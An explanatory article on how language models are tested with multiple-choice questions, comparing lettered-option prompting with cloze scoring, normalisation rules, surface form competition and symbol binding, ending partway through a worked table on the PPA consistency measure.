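# Multiple-choice prompting of language models: labelled options and the chosen letter

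## Two ways to put a multiple-choice question to a language model

A multiple-choice question lists a few possible answers, or options, one of which counts as correct. Researchers rely heavily on such questions to test language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT. They are the most common kind of test for models that have had only their first round of training, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues note in *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for running these tests. Their appeal is that they are easy to mark, since a chosen option can be checked against an answer key, whereas an essay needs a judge.

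A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, so to get a choice from it, the tester has to decide what text to put in and which probabilities to look at. Two methods are the most common. In the labelled format, the prompt lists every option under a label, usually a letter, and the model replies with one label. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester measures how much probability the model gives to each option's text as a continuation. (A cloze test is a fill-in-the-blank exercise.) The same model's scores under the two methods can differ by tens of percentage points, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

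### Tokens, probabilities and prompts

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, and a rarer one may take several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, gives the example of a model that reads "Can you come" and might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. To write text, the model's software picks a next token, adds it to the end and repeats. A multiple-choice test doesn't require the model to write anything, because the tester can read the probabilities for any text they supply.

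The probability of a longer answer is a product. If the answer $y$ consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and follows the prompt $x$, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token either lowers the product or leaves it unchanged, which causes much of the trouble with cloze scoring.

The prompt may contain solved examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called a prompt zero-shot if it had no examples, one-shot if it had one, and few-shot if it had several (typically 10 to 100 in their tests; five is now common). The examples act only as text in the prompt and don't change the model's weights. Among other things, they show the form of the reply, for instance that a single letter follows the word "Answer:".

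A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or match human preferences. Either kind may write out its reasoning before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. Neither format requires one, and in the simplest version of each, the tester reads the probabilities immediately after "Answer:". Cloze scoring can also include written reasoning. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, runs the question, the model's reasoning and the candidate answer through the model as one sequence.

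### One question in both formats

CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday-knowledge questions, contains one about a man who wants to get under water. Here it is in the labelled format, with two of the dataset's own options and a third made up for the purpose:

```
Question: A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?
A. Puddle
B. Whirlpool bath
C. A bucket left out in the rain
Answer:
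```

The layout follows *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022). The tester runs this prompt through the model once and reads the letter probabilities, which are the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the next token. The tester takes the most probable of these letters as the model's answer, which should be B here, and ignores all other tokens.

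Most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. The "B" in the list and the "B" after "Answer:" can therefore be two unrelated entries in the vocabulary. Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list so that the two tokens match.

For cloze scoring, the tester deletes the options:

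```
Question: A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?
Answer:
```

The tester then appends " Puddle", records the probability of that text, and does the same with " Whirlpool bath" and with the bucket. The prompt doesn't list the options, so the model assigns each probability without access to the other two options. An option such as "none of the above" therefore makes no sense in this format, and Gu and colleagues regard this limitation as absolute.

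The formats also differ in how many passes through the model they need. A question with $n$ options takes one pass in the labelled format and $n$ in cloze scoring, or $2n$ if the scoring rule needs a second probability for each option. Across their experiments, Robinson and colleagues needed 4.3 times fewer calls to the model with labels than with the cloze rules they tested.

Robinson and colleagues call the two formats "multiple choice prompting" and "cloze prompting", while other authors call them "multiple-choice formulation" and "cloze formulation". Some studies combine the two. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, listed the options after "(A)", "(B)" and so on, but scored the text of each answer and not its letter. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, test a "hybrid" that lists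 the options without letters and also scores their text. These combinations are useful because the labelled format both puts the alternatives in the prompt and requires the model to reply with a symbol, and a model could benefit from seeing the alternatives but still have trouble replying with the right symbol.

### Three rules for scoring an answer's text

In the labelled format, every reply is one token long, so replies can be compared directly. Cloze scoring compares strings that differ in length and in how unusual they are, which requires a rule, and three such rules are in common use.

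Raw probability takes the product as it stands:

$$S_{\text{raw}}(y) = P(y \mid x).$$

Length normalisation takes the $n$th root of that product, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer:

$$S_{\text{length}}(y) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) \right)^{1/n}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Many papers write it as the average log-probability per token, which ranks the options identically.

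Unconditional normalisation divides by the probability of the same answer when the question is missing and the prompt is only the word "Answer:":

$$S_{\text{division}}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid \text{“Answer:”})}.$$

The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

These rules can give three different answers to the same question. The probabilities and token counts in the following table are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

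| Option | Tokens | Raw probability | Probability after a bare "Answer:" | Length-normalised | After division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | 1 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 10 |
| Whirlpool bath | 2 | 0.015 | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 150 |
| A bucket left out in the rain | 7 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.193 | 10 |

"Puddle" has the highest raw probability, mainly because it is a single, fairly ordinary word. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that when options differ in length, choosing by raw probability often means choosing the shortest.

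With length normalisation, the bucket wins, although it was two thousand times less probable than the puddle. A long phrase tends to contain several tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding words, as "rain" is almost certain after "A bucket left out in the". These tokens raise the average but have nothing to do with the question.

After the division, "whirlpool bath" has the highest score. The phrase is rare, but the question raises its probability by a factor of 150, compared with a factor of ten for each of the other options.

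"Length" can mean the number of tokens, characters or bytes, so calling a score "length-normalised" does not specify how it was calculated. The number of tokens in an answer depends on the tokenizer, so, as *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains, two models that give identical probabilities to every string can still have different per-token scores. Dividing the log-probability by the number of characters or bytes avoids this, but it can also change which answer scores highest. With the invented numbers, the natural log-probability per character is about −0.65 for the puddle, −0.30 for the whirlpool bath and −0.40 for the bucket, so the whirlpool bath now comes first.

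Results on real data disagree in much the same way. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) ran the largest GPT-3 model on several datasets without solved examples. They used per-token normalisation and a version of division that replaces the bare "Answer:" with a short phrase suited to the task. Three of their datasets show the pattern. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

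| Dataset | Raw | Length-normalised | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

Each rule wins once, by margins of 6 to 20 points over the next best. Nothing about the model differs between the columns.

Testers have mostly chosen a scoring rule by trial. Brown and colleagues used the per-token rule for most tasks but switched to division for ARC, OpenBookQA and the reading-comprehension dataset RACE, where it gave better results on development questions. Gu and colleagues compared four rules (raw, per token, per character, division) on 15 base models and ten datasets. Per-character scoring was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, and division was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA, so their standard fixes one rule per dataset. They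 explain some of these choices by noting that datasets where division works best tend to have unexpected words in their options, which a model is unlikely to produce unprompted.

Some of the differences are accidental. On BoolQ, whose only options are "yes" and "no", a few models did slightly better under per-character scoring, which Gu and colleagues attribute to "yes" having one more letter than "no".

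Choosing a rule by the score it produces is uncomfortable, since the tester is then adjusting the measurement to suit what is being measured. Robinson and colleagues deliberately went further and scored the cloze side of their comparison with whichever rule did best on the test questions themselves. They called the result an unrealistically strong baseline.

### Surface form competition

To explain why dividing by the unconditional probability can help, Holtzman and colleagues proposed what they call surface form competition. A surface form is a particular wording of an idea. In cloze scoring, a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, not just the listed options, and many of those strings are correct answers that are not on the list. For the man who wants to be under water, "Bathtub" and "A bathtub" are good answers and easier to produce than "Whirlpool bath". The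 probabilities of all strings must sum to 1, so any probability given to "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". The model may therefore put most of its probability on the right idea and still rank "Puddle" above "Whirlpool bath", the only wording of that idea among the options.

They give another example, a question about the most populous nation in North America. When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives the higher probability to "USA". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it gives the higher probability to "Canada", although the meaning of the options has not changed.

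The wording of an answer can greatly affect its probability even when the options are in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues scored answer text after a lettered list. In one example, the correct option, "devoted", received a probability of 0.04, while the paraphrase "dedicated", which was not on the list, received 0.94.

Division counteracts this by cancelling whatever makes a wording rare in general. By Bayes' rule,

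$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y)} = \frac{P(x \mid y)}{P(x)},$$

and since the question $x$ is the same for every option, ranking options by the ratio amounts to ranking them by how probable each makes the question. "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath" can then both score well without taking anything from each other. In practice the unconditional probability $P(y)$ is hard to estimate, because a model has little basis for predicting an answer out of nowhere, and Holtzman and colleagues found that their estimates varied wildly. Hence the task-specific phrase. For questions about causes the denominator is the probability of the answer after the word "because"; for CommonsenseQA it is the probability after "? the answer is:".

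Two of their results bear on the explanation itself. One uses COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, where the task can be reversed to score the fixed premise after each option. The scored string is then the same every time, so no wording has an advantage, and every scoring rule did well. The other is a sanity check that leaves out the question and picks the option with the highest unconditional probability. The largest GPT-3 model scored 10.6% this way on OpenBookQA, which has four options and a chance level of 25%. The right answers in that dataset evidently tend to be the less common strings, which is when raw probability goes wrong and dividing by the unconditional probability helps.

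Still, a rise in accuracy does not show that competition between wordings was the cause. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, pressed this objection and set out to measure the competition. For each option $\ell$ in the list $L$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all wordings that mean the same, $\ell$ included. The amount of competition is the probability that falls on the unlisted wordings:

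$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x).$$

The left side cannot be computed because nobody can list every synonym, but the bound on the right needs only the probabilities of the options. The bound also gives a test for single questions. If the probability outside the options is smaller than the top option's lead over the runner-up, competition cannot have changed the outcome, even if all of the missing probability belonged to synonyms of the runner-up. In the paper's example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the lead of 0.20, so competition cannot have changed the answer.

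The invented numbers in the table above fail that test badly. The three options together hold about 0.035 of the probability, leaving about 0.965 elsewhere, and the puddle leads the whirlpool bath by only 0.005. Competition could easily have decided the question, but it may not have, since the 0.965 might equally be on "He should" and "I don't know".

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that listing the options in the prompt and adding a solved example or two directly reduces the problem. With two examples and an instruction-tuned model, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on each of their three datasets. However, putting more probability on the options did not reliably improve accuracy, and for some base models accuracy fell. They also raise a theoretical worry about division. An option that suits many questions has a high unconditional probability, so division lowers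 its score, and competition between questions replaces competition between wordings.

Surface form competition therefore seems to be a real problem for cloze scoring, and the bound shows when it can be ruled out. It explains less well why models choose wrong options in general. The labelled format mostly avoids the problem, because the letter B has almost no synonyms.

### Where the labelled format came from

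When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, cloze scoring was the natural choice because a base model continues text. Brown and colleagues tested the model by comparing the probabilities of continuations. The labelled format entered common use that September with the MMLU benchmark, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They collected 15,908 four-option questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Their prompt opened with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about" and the subject, gave up to five solved examples, and ended in "Answer: ". They took the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the prediction. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, and the three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the 25% expected from guessing. Those figures alone do not show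 whether the smaller models lacked the knowledge or could not handle the letters.

DeepMind used labels for its models Gopher and Chinchilla, though only on a few datasets. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) introduced Gopher, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 60.0% on MMLU for Gopher and 67.6% for the smaller Chinchilla, both with five examples. In the second paper, Chinchilla scored 82.3% on the high-school part of RACE, Gopher 71.6% and GPT-3 46.8%, but according to a note beneath the figures, the GPT-3 result is not comparable because the prompt format was different. Nobody had measured how much of the gap came from the format.

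In 2022, Robinson and colleagues compared labelled options with cloze scoring. Apart from the Gopher and Chinchilla papers, they knew of only a few recent uses of labels, including a study of medical questions, and none had isolated the effect of the format. They argued that cloze scoring confuses the probability of a sentence with the probability that the sentence is the correct answer. For example, a model asked which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth* may give the correct line a low score because Shakespeare's English is rare. Scoring only the letters avoids this problem. They tested both formats on 20 datasets, using the same plain wording throughout. The labelled format did better on most of them when the model was good at symbol binding, the ability to connect each label with its option.

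Researchers still use cloze scoring. Gu and colleagues run every base model in both formats and report the better score. In October 2026 Qian and colleagues recommended cloze scoring for tracking the early training of models with 2 billion parameters, because its scores rose more steadily, were further above chance and ranked the models more consistently. Its advantage was smaller in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

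## How showing labelled options changes accuracy

In 2022 Robinson and colleagues argued for labels partly because cloze scoring penalises odd wording, requires choosing a normalisation rule and needs extra passes through the model. They also argued that labels let the model compare the options with each other, whereas cloze scoring compares only their final scores.

The argument about computation has weakened since then. Most of the work in cloze scoring goes into processing the same question again for each option, but a program can process it once and reuse the result. *JET* (Ding, 2026) did this and ran 541 questions about 2.2 times as fast with identical outputs, although part of the speedup came from also changing how the program clears its memory. Experiments can test the other arguments, which concern accuracy.

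### Codex, GPT-3 and 20 datasets

Robinson and colleagues first compared three OpenAI models on three datasets, with five solved examples in each prompt. GPT-3 was a base model. They describe Instruct and Codex as versions of GPT-3 trained further, Instruct on following instructions and Codex on Python code. In StoryCloze, the model chooses which of two endings fits a short story. RACE-m is the middle-school part of the RACE reading test. The figures are percentages of correct answers, and each cloze figure comes from whichever scoring rule did best.

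| Dataset | GPT-3, cloze | GPT-3, labels | Instruct, cloze | Instruct, labels | Codex, cloze | Codex, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 57.4 | 41.4 | 58.4 | 77.4 | 65.6 | 83.0 |
| StoryCloze | 76.4 | 70.8 | 82.4 | 97.6 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| RACE-m | 57.2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 67.0 | 89.2 |

GPT-3 scored lower with labelled options on all three datasets, while the other two models scored 13 to 23 points higher. On OpenBookQA, Codex's labelled score was twice GPT-3's, although its best cloze score was only 8 points higher. Most of the difference in labelled scores probably comes from Codex's ability to use the format rather than its knowledge of science, since a model learns little elementary science from Python files.

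They then ran Codex on 20 datasets, including school science, medical exams, news classification and riddles. Accuracy with labelled options was higher than with the best cloze rule by an average of 8.3 points with no examples, 12.2 with one and 9.7 with as many as fitted in the prompt. On nine datasets, the labelled score beat the previous record, which usually belonged to a model built or tuned for that task. They concluded that cloze scoring had led researchers to underestimate language models.

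The largest gain, 44.3 points with many examples, was on Cosmos QA, a reading test whose text has irregular spacing. Odd spacing lowers the probability of a string but hardly affects the probability of a letter, so this gain reflects a flaw in the dataset as much as a merit of the labels. Without Cosmos QA, the 9.7-point average gain falls to about 8. That average also leaves out HellaSwag and MMLU, because the researchers lacked the computing power to finish the cloze runs. On HellaSwag, Codex scored 73.6% with labels and many examples. Holtzman and colleagues had already got 77.2% from GPT-3 with cloze scoring and no examples, so labels would probably have scored lower than cloze scoring on HellaSwag.

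Cloze scoring was more accurate than the labelled format on four datasets when the prompt had many examples: the news dataset AG News, the physical-commonsense dataset PIQA, RiddleSense, and Winogrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. Robinson and colleagues point out that three of these tend to have short options, often a single word, so length and wording matter less and cloze scoring behaves more like the labelled format. This would explain similar accuracy, but not cloze scoring's 7.4-point lead on RiddleSense. For PIQA, they suggest that some very long options make it harder to connect letters with options, and that many of the questions read naturally as text to continue.

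Accuracy with labelled options also depended on whether the prompt included examples, which the averages don't show. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one passage follows from another, with three possible answers. On the first part of ANLI, Codex scored 33.2% with labels and no examples, which is chance level, and 61.7% with labels and one example.

Codex may have memorised the test questions, but Robinson and colleagues argue that this would have raised the cloze scores too. That argument is weak on its own, since exam questions on the web often come with lettered options and a letter as the key, and memorising these might help only in the labelled format. However, the researchers also shuffled the options, which should have lowered accuracy if Codex had remembered letters, and they found no systematic drop.

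### Scrambled spelling

To find out why labels helped, Robinson and colleagues damaged the text of the options. In one version they randomly switched letters between capitals and lower case, so "puddle" might become "pUDdLe". In the other they inserted random spaces before, after or inside words. Codex then answered questions from the same three datasets with three examples in the prompt.

Random capitals lowered cloze scores by 12.4 points and random spaces lowered them by 10.3, averaged over the datasets and cloze rules. Labelled scores fell by 1.3 and 0.5 points, respectively. On OpenBookQA, for example, random capitals lowered the score for cloze scoring with division from 65.2% to 49.6%, and the labelled score from 82.4% to 79.8%.

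They meant the test to address two of their claims, that labels separate an answer's merit from the probability of its wording and that labels allow comparison. It supports the first claim well but provides little evidence about the second. A model that judged each option alone by its meaning, and then gave the letter of the best one, would hardly be affected by scrambled spelling, even though it never compared the options. To test for comparison, an experimenter has to change whether the model has access to the alternatives while keeping the form of the reply fixed.

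### Listing the options without letters

In 2023, Wiegreffe and colleagues compared three prompt formats. The first contained only the question, and they scored the text of each option. The second also listed the options in a sentence, as in "answer choices: snacks, naps, kites, or warmth", and they again scored the text. The third labelled the options with letters, and they scored the letters. The second format therefore shows the model the alternatives without requiring it to answer with a letter.

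They tested six models. Three were base models: OPT 30B from Meta and two sizes of GPT-3, called curie (about 7 billion parameters) and davinci (about 175 billion). The other three had further training: OpenAI's davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, and Google's FLAN-T5, which has 11 billion parameters. The datasets were OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions. FLAN-T5's training had included the first two datasets, so its MMLU results are the fairest to use. These are the percentages correct on MMLU with one solved example, where guessing would give 25%:

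| Model | Question only | Question only, after division | Options in a sentence | Lettered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | 34.2 | 36.9 | 31.2 | 26.4 |
| OPT 30B | 33.9 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 38.5 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1 | 42.1 | 38.6 | 40.1 |
| FLAN-T5 | 34.2 | 39.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

For the last two models, nearly all of the gain comes from listing the options. Text-davinci-003 gained 12.5 points over its best question-only score when the options appeared in a sentence, and less than 1 further point when it could reply with a letter. So seeing the alternatives helps a capable model, as the comparison argument predicts. But the list also shows which wordings the tester will accept, and it may help a model that doesn't know the answer make a better guess, so comparison may not account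 for all of the gain.

Listing the possible answers lowered accuracy for curie and OPT 30B, and labelling the answers with letters lowered it further, almost to chance. These models had some of the knowledge needed to answer but could not use it when the prompt listed the options.

### Probability mass on answer choices

The same experiment tested the idea that unlisted wordings take probability away from the right answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues defined the probability mass on answer choices as the total probability that the model gives to the strings it may choose from:

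$$\text{PMA}(L, x) = \sum_{\ell \in L} P(\ell \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $L$ is the set of options, or of letters in the lettered format. If the mass is 1, the model puts no probability on anything else. (The sum can exceed 1 if one option begins with the whole of another, as "200" may begin with "2", but few questions have such options.)

Competition between wordings cannot have changed the model's answer when the probability outside the answer options, $1 - \text{PMA}$, is smaller than the top option's lead over the runner-up.

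On MMLU with one example, the average mass was between 2.5% and 4.9% in the question-only format, depending on the model. Listing the options in a sentence raised it to between 58% and 95%, and letters raised it to at least 97.6% for every model. The share of questions on which competition between wordings could be ruled out also rose, from less than 4% for every model to between 78% and 100%. Accuracy nevertheless fell to near chance for two of the six models, whereas all six should have improved if this competition had been the main thing holding them back. Across all prompts on MMLU, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy was −0.84 for both curie and OPT 30B, 0.98 for text-davinci-003 and 1.00 for FLAN-T5.

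The reason is easier to see when each probability is split into two factors:

$$P(\ell \mid x) = \text{PMA}(L, x) \times \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{\text{PMA}(L, x)}.$$

The first factor is the same for every option, so only the second, the option's share of the mass, determines which option is chosen. When given lettered options, Curie put 98.5% of its probability on the four letters, so it correctly predicted that a letter should come next, but how it divided that probability among them hardly depended on which letter was right.

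Wiegreffe and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and confirmed that the options and the question have different effects. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the average probability mass on the options from about 0 to 67%, while accuracy changed by 6 points. Adding the question raised the mass by 3 points and accuracy by 12. The list of options mostly affects the form of the reply, while the question mostly moves probability between the options.

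Based on these results, they recommend leaving the options out and normalising the probabilities for a base model, and listing the options under letters without normalising for an instruction-tuned model. Normalising by dividing by the unconditional probability lowered text-davinci-003's MMLU score with lettered options from 65.3% to 52.9%. The division corrects for rare wording, which isn't a problem when the answer is a letter.

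The advice from Wiegreffe and colleagues only roughly fits the models they tested. Davinci-instruct-beta had instruction training, yet with one example in the prompt it did best on all three datasets without options and with division. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 70.7% this way and 51.3% with letters. Its scores were close to those of davinci, which OpenAI may have used to make it. Wiegreffe and colleagues had no confirmed pair of models that differed only in instruction training, and they said their results could not isolate its effect.

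### When a model starts to benefit from labels

Results from later base models show that instruction training does not determine whether a model benefits from labelled options. Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models in both formats with five examples. The table gives results for seven of them on MMLU and HellaSwag, where chance accuracy is 25%.

| Base model | MMLU, labels | MMLU, cloze | HellaSwag, labels | HellaSwag, cloze |
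|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 28.0 | 42.1 | 27.7 | 79.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 40.4 | 37.1 | 52.4 | 70.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 46.2 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 54.4 | 42.4 | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 66.6 | 51.1 | 63.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 79.8 | 60.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 |

The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and size explains little here. StableLM2-1.6B could use labels, while the larger Falcon-7B could not. From OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424, a newer version of the same size from the Allen Institute for AI, the cloze score on MMLU rose by 2 points and the labelled score by 26. The new version would seem to know slightly more than the old one if judged only by the cloze scores, but to have gone from knowing nothing to knowing a good deal if judged only by the labelled scores.

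Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424's scores on MMLU during training. At first its labelled score stayed at chance while its cloze score rose. After about 400 billion tokens the labelled score began to climb, and it ended well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. The 400-billion-token figure comes from one model and one dataset. The failure of the fully trained OLMo-7B suggests that a different mix of training text could make the figure much higher or lower.

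Such models used to be rare. According to Gu and colleagues, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic was the only one of the original models in HELM, a large comparison from Stanford University, that could take full advantage of labels. Current models can do so at much smaller sizes. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The smallest base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, scored 51.3% on MMLU with labels and no examples, and 33.6% by cloze scoring.

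Their 22 models also form 11 pairs of a base model and its further-trained version, which allows the comparison that was missing in 2023. On MMLU with labels and no examples, the base model scored higher in six of the 11 pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores were 64.7% and 65.4%. So a recent base model hardly needs instruction training to answer ordinary exam questions with a letter.

### Does the best format depend on the question?

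Lee and colleagues argue that the best format depends on the kind of task. Without examples, their models did much better with labels when the task was to answer a question, and much better with cloze scoring when it was to continue a text. The first two columns of figures are averages over all 22 models without examples, and the last two are for one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with one example.

| Dataset | All models, labels | All models, cloze | Qwen3-8B-Base, labels, one example | Qwen3-8B-Base, cloze, one example |
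|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1 | 62.6 | 97.5 | 79.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 | 93.0 | 55.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 | 77.7 | 51.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5 | 43.9 | 87.9 | 45.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4 | 39.7 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 |
| PIQA | 60.3 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 65.6 | 68.4 | 68.6 |

Their explanation is that models learn by predicting how text continues, so cloze scoring suits a task like HellaSwag, while a question such as "Which of the following is...?" makes sense only if the options are shown. Gu and colleagues had guessed at a similar explanation when they found that even Llama3-70B did better with cloze scoring on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They wondered whether labelled options would give higher accuracy than cloze scoring on these tasks as models improved.

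Stronger models can now score higher with labelled options than with cloze scoring. Without examples, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 29.2% on HellaSwag with labels, barely above chance. One example raised this to 84.5%, which is 8 points above its cloze score. Only one of the 22 models did better with labels on HellaSwag without examples, but eight did with five examples. On PIQA, 11 did better with labels when given five examples. A single example cannot teach a model much about everyday events, so the very low scores without examples must come largely from the prompt, which ends in "Completion:" and so is more naturally followed by a sentence than a letter. The task itself does lower weaker models' accuracy with labels. Even with five examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.1% on HellaSwag with labels, against 78.7% by cloze scoring.

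The gaps in favour of labelled options are also partly due to set-up. For questions, Lee and colleagues scored each option directly after the question mark, without the word "Answer:", and normalised by the number of tokens throughout. On CommonsenseQA, adding one example to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B-Base's cloze score from 31.1% to 70.8%. On OpenBookQA, dividing each option's probability by its probability without the question would probably have helped, since this beat per-token scoring by 10 points on average across the 15 models Gu and colleagues tested. Neither change would close the gap, but labels probably add less on these datasets than the 30 points in the averages.

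Adding examples to the prompt can also lower accuracy when the options are labelled. Llama-3.2-1B scored 67.4% on ARC-Easy with labels and no examples, but 37.9% with labels and ten examples. Its cloze score rose from 55.0% to 70.0% with the same change, so which method scores higher for this model depends on the number of examples.

The best format might vary between questions within a task as well as between tasks, so Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose a format for each question. When they trained it on rules written by people, such as using cloze scoring only where the option completes the sentence, accuracy fell on almost every dataset, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA. When they trained it on records of which format had worked better for the model, average accuracy rose by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, compared with the better single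 format, and changed little on the other datasets.

These gains probably don't show what they seem to show. By the paper's description, the classifier's input includes the index of the answer. Suppose that a model without examples replies with the same letter to every HellaSwag question. It is then right on the quarter of questions whose answer has that letter. A classifier that knows where the answer is can send exactly those questions to the labelled format and the rest to cloze scoring. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose cloze score was 62.7%, this trick would give

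$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.627 \approx 0.72,$$

and the reported score is 71.8%. On PIQA, with two options and a cloze score of 76.7%, it would give 88.3%, and the reported score is 88.4%. The agreement is close enough to suggest that the classifier learned where labels are right by accident. If so, there is still no good evidence that choosing a format question by question helps.

### What evaluators do now

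Many published scores for the same benchmark are hard to compare because they come from different formats. Gu and colleagues cite scores on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples in the prompt. A public leaderboard that used cloze scoring listed Llama2-13B at 59.4% and Llama3-8B at 60.2%, practically a tie. Meta's own figures, which used labels, were 67.6% and 78.6%.

The OLMES rule of keeping the better of a base model's two scores is meant to prevent this. It also keeps a model from scoring at chance just because it cannot answer by letter, and it lets strong models score above the level where cloze scores level off. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with labels and 69.0% by cloze scoring. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's next generation of models, follows the same rule.

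Taking the higher score can mix differences in what models know with differences in whether they can use the labelled format. Under this rule, Falcon-7B gets 42.1% on MMLU from cloze scoring and OLMo-7B-0424 gets 54.4% from labelled options, a gap of 12 points. The two are level when both are scored by cloze. Gu and colleagues publish both scores in their appendix, so readers can compare models on the same format.

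Some benchmarks use different formats for different types of model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned models. The paper recommends written answers for most purposes because cloze scoring can be difficult for base models without examples.

*Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) scores base models by cloze on MMLU and six other benchmarks, on the grounds that labels typically need examples and cloze scoring doesn't. This is out of date as a general rule. Without any examples, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 76.0% on MMLU with labels and 42.5% by cloze scoring. The reasoning still holds for small or briefly trained models, and for continuation tasks such as HellaSwag.

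For small models, it is still safest to run both formats. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) does this for models with weights compressed to save memory. The study rescores tests of truthfulness and social bias with three cloze rules and with lettered options in two orders, and adds 1,000 ARC-Easy questions as a control. Reversing the order helps because a model that follows the letter rather than the content will choose a different option when the options move.

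## How a model connects each label to its option

To reply with the right letter, a model has to judge which option is best and find the letter beside it. Finding the letter requires symbol binding, the ability to connect each label to its option, which has to work whatever order the options are in. Falcon-7B did much better on MMLU with cloze scoring than with labelled options, so it had some of the knowledge but could not express it as a letter.

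Robinson and colleagues, who introduced the term, give an example of GPT-3 failing at this. With "Pizza", "Lollipop" and "French beans" as A, B and C, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to A. When "Pizza" and "French beans" swapped places, GPT-3 still gave the highest probability to A, which now stood for "French beans".

### Proportion of Plurality Agreement

Robinson and colleagues turned this reordering into a measure, which they call Proportion of Plurality Agreement (PPA). A question with $n$ options has $n!$ possible orderings. The tester runs all of them, notes which option (not which letter) the model chooses each time, and takes the share of orderings that yield the most common choice:

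$$\text{PPA} = \max_{o} \; \frac{\text{number of orderings in which the model chooses option } o}{n!}.$$

A dataset's score is the average over its questions. The table gives a worked example using the question about the man who wants to be under water, with invented choices for three models.

| A | B | C | Fairly consistent model | Model that always replies A | Model that always picks the puddle |
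|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | Whirlpool bath | Bucket | Whirlpool bath | Puddle | Puddle |
| Puddle | Bucket | Whirlpool bath | Whirlpool bath | Puddle | Puddle |
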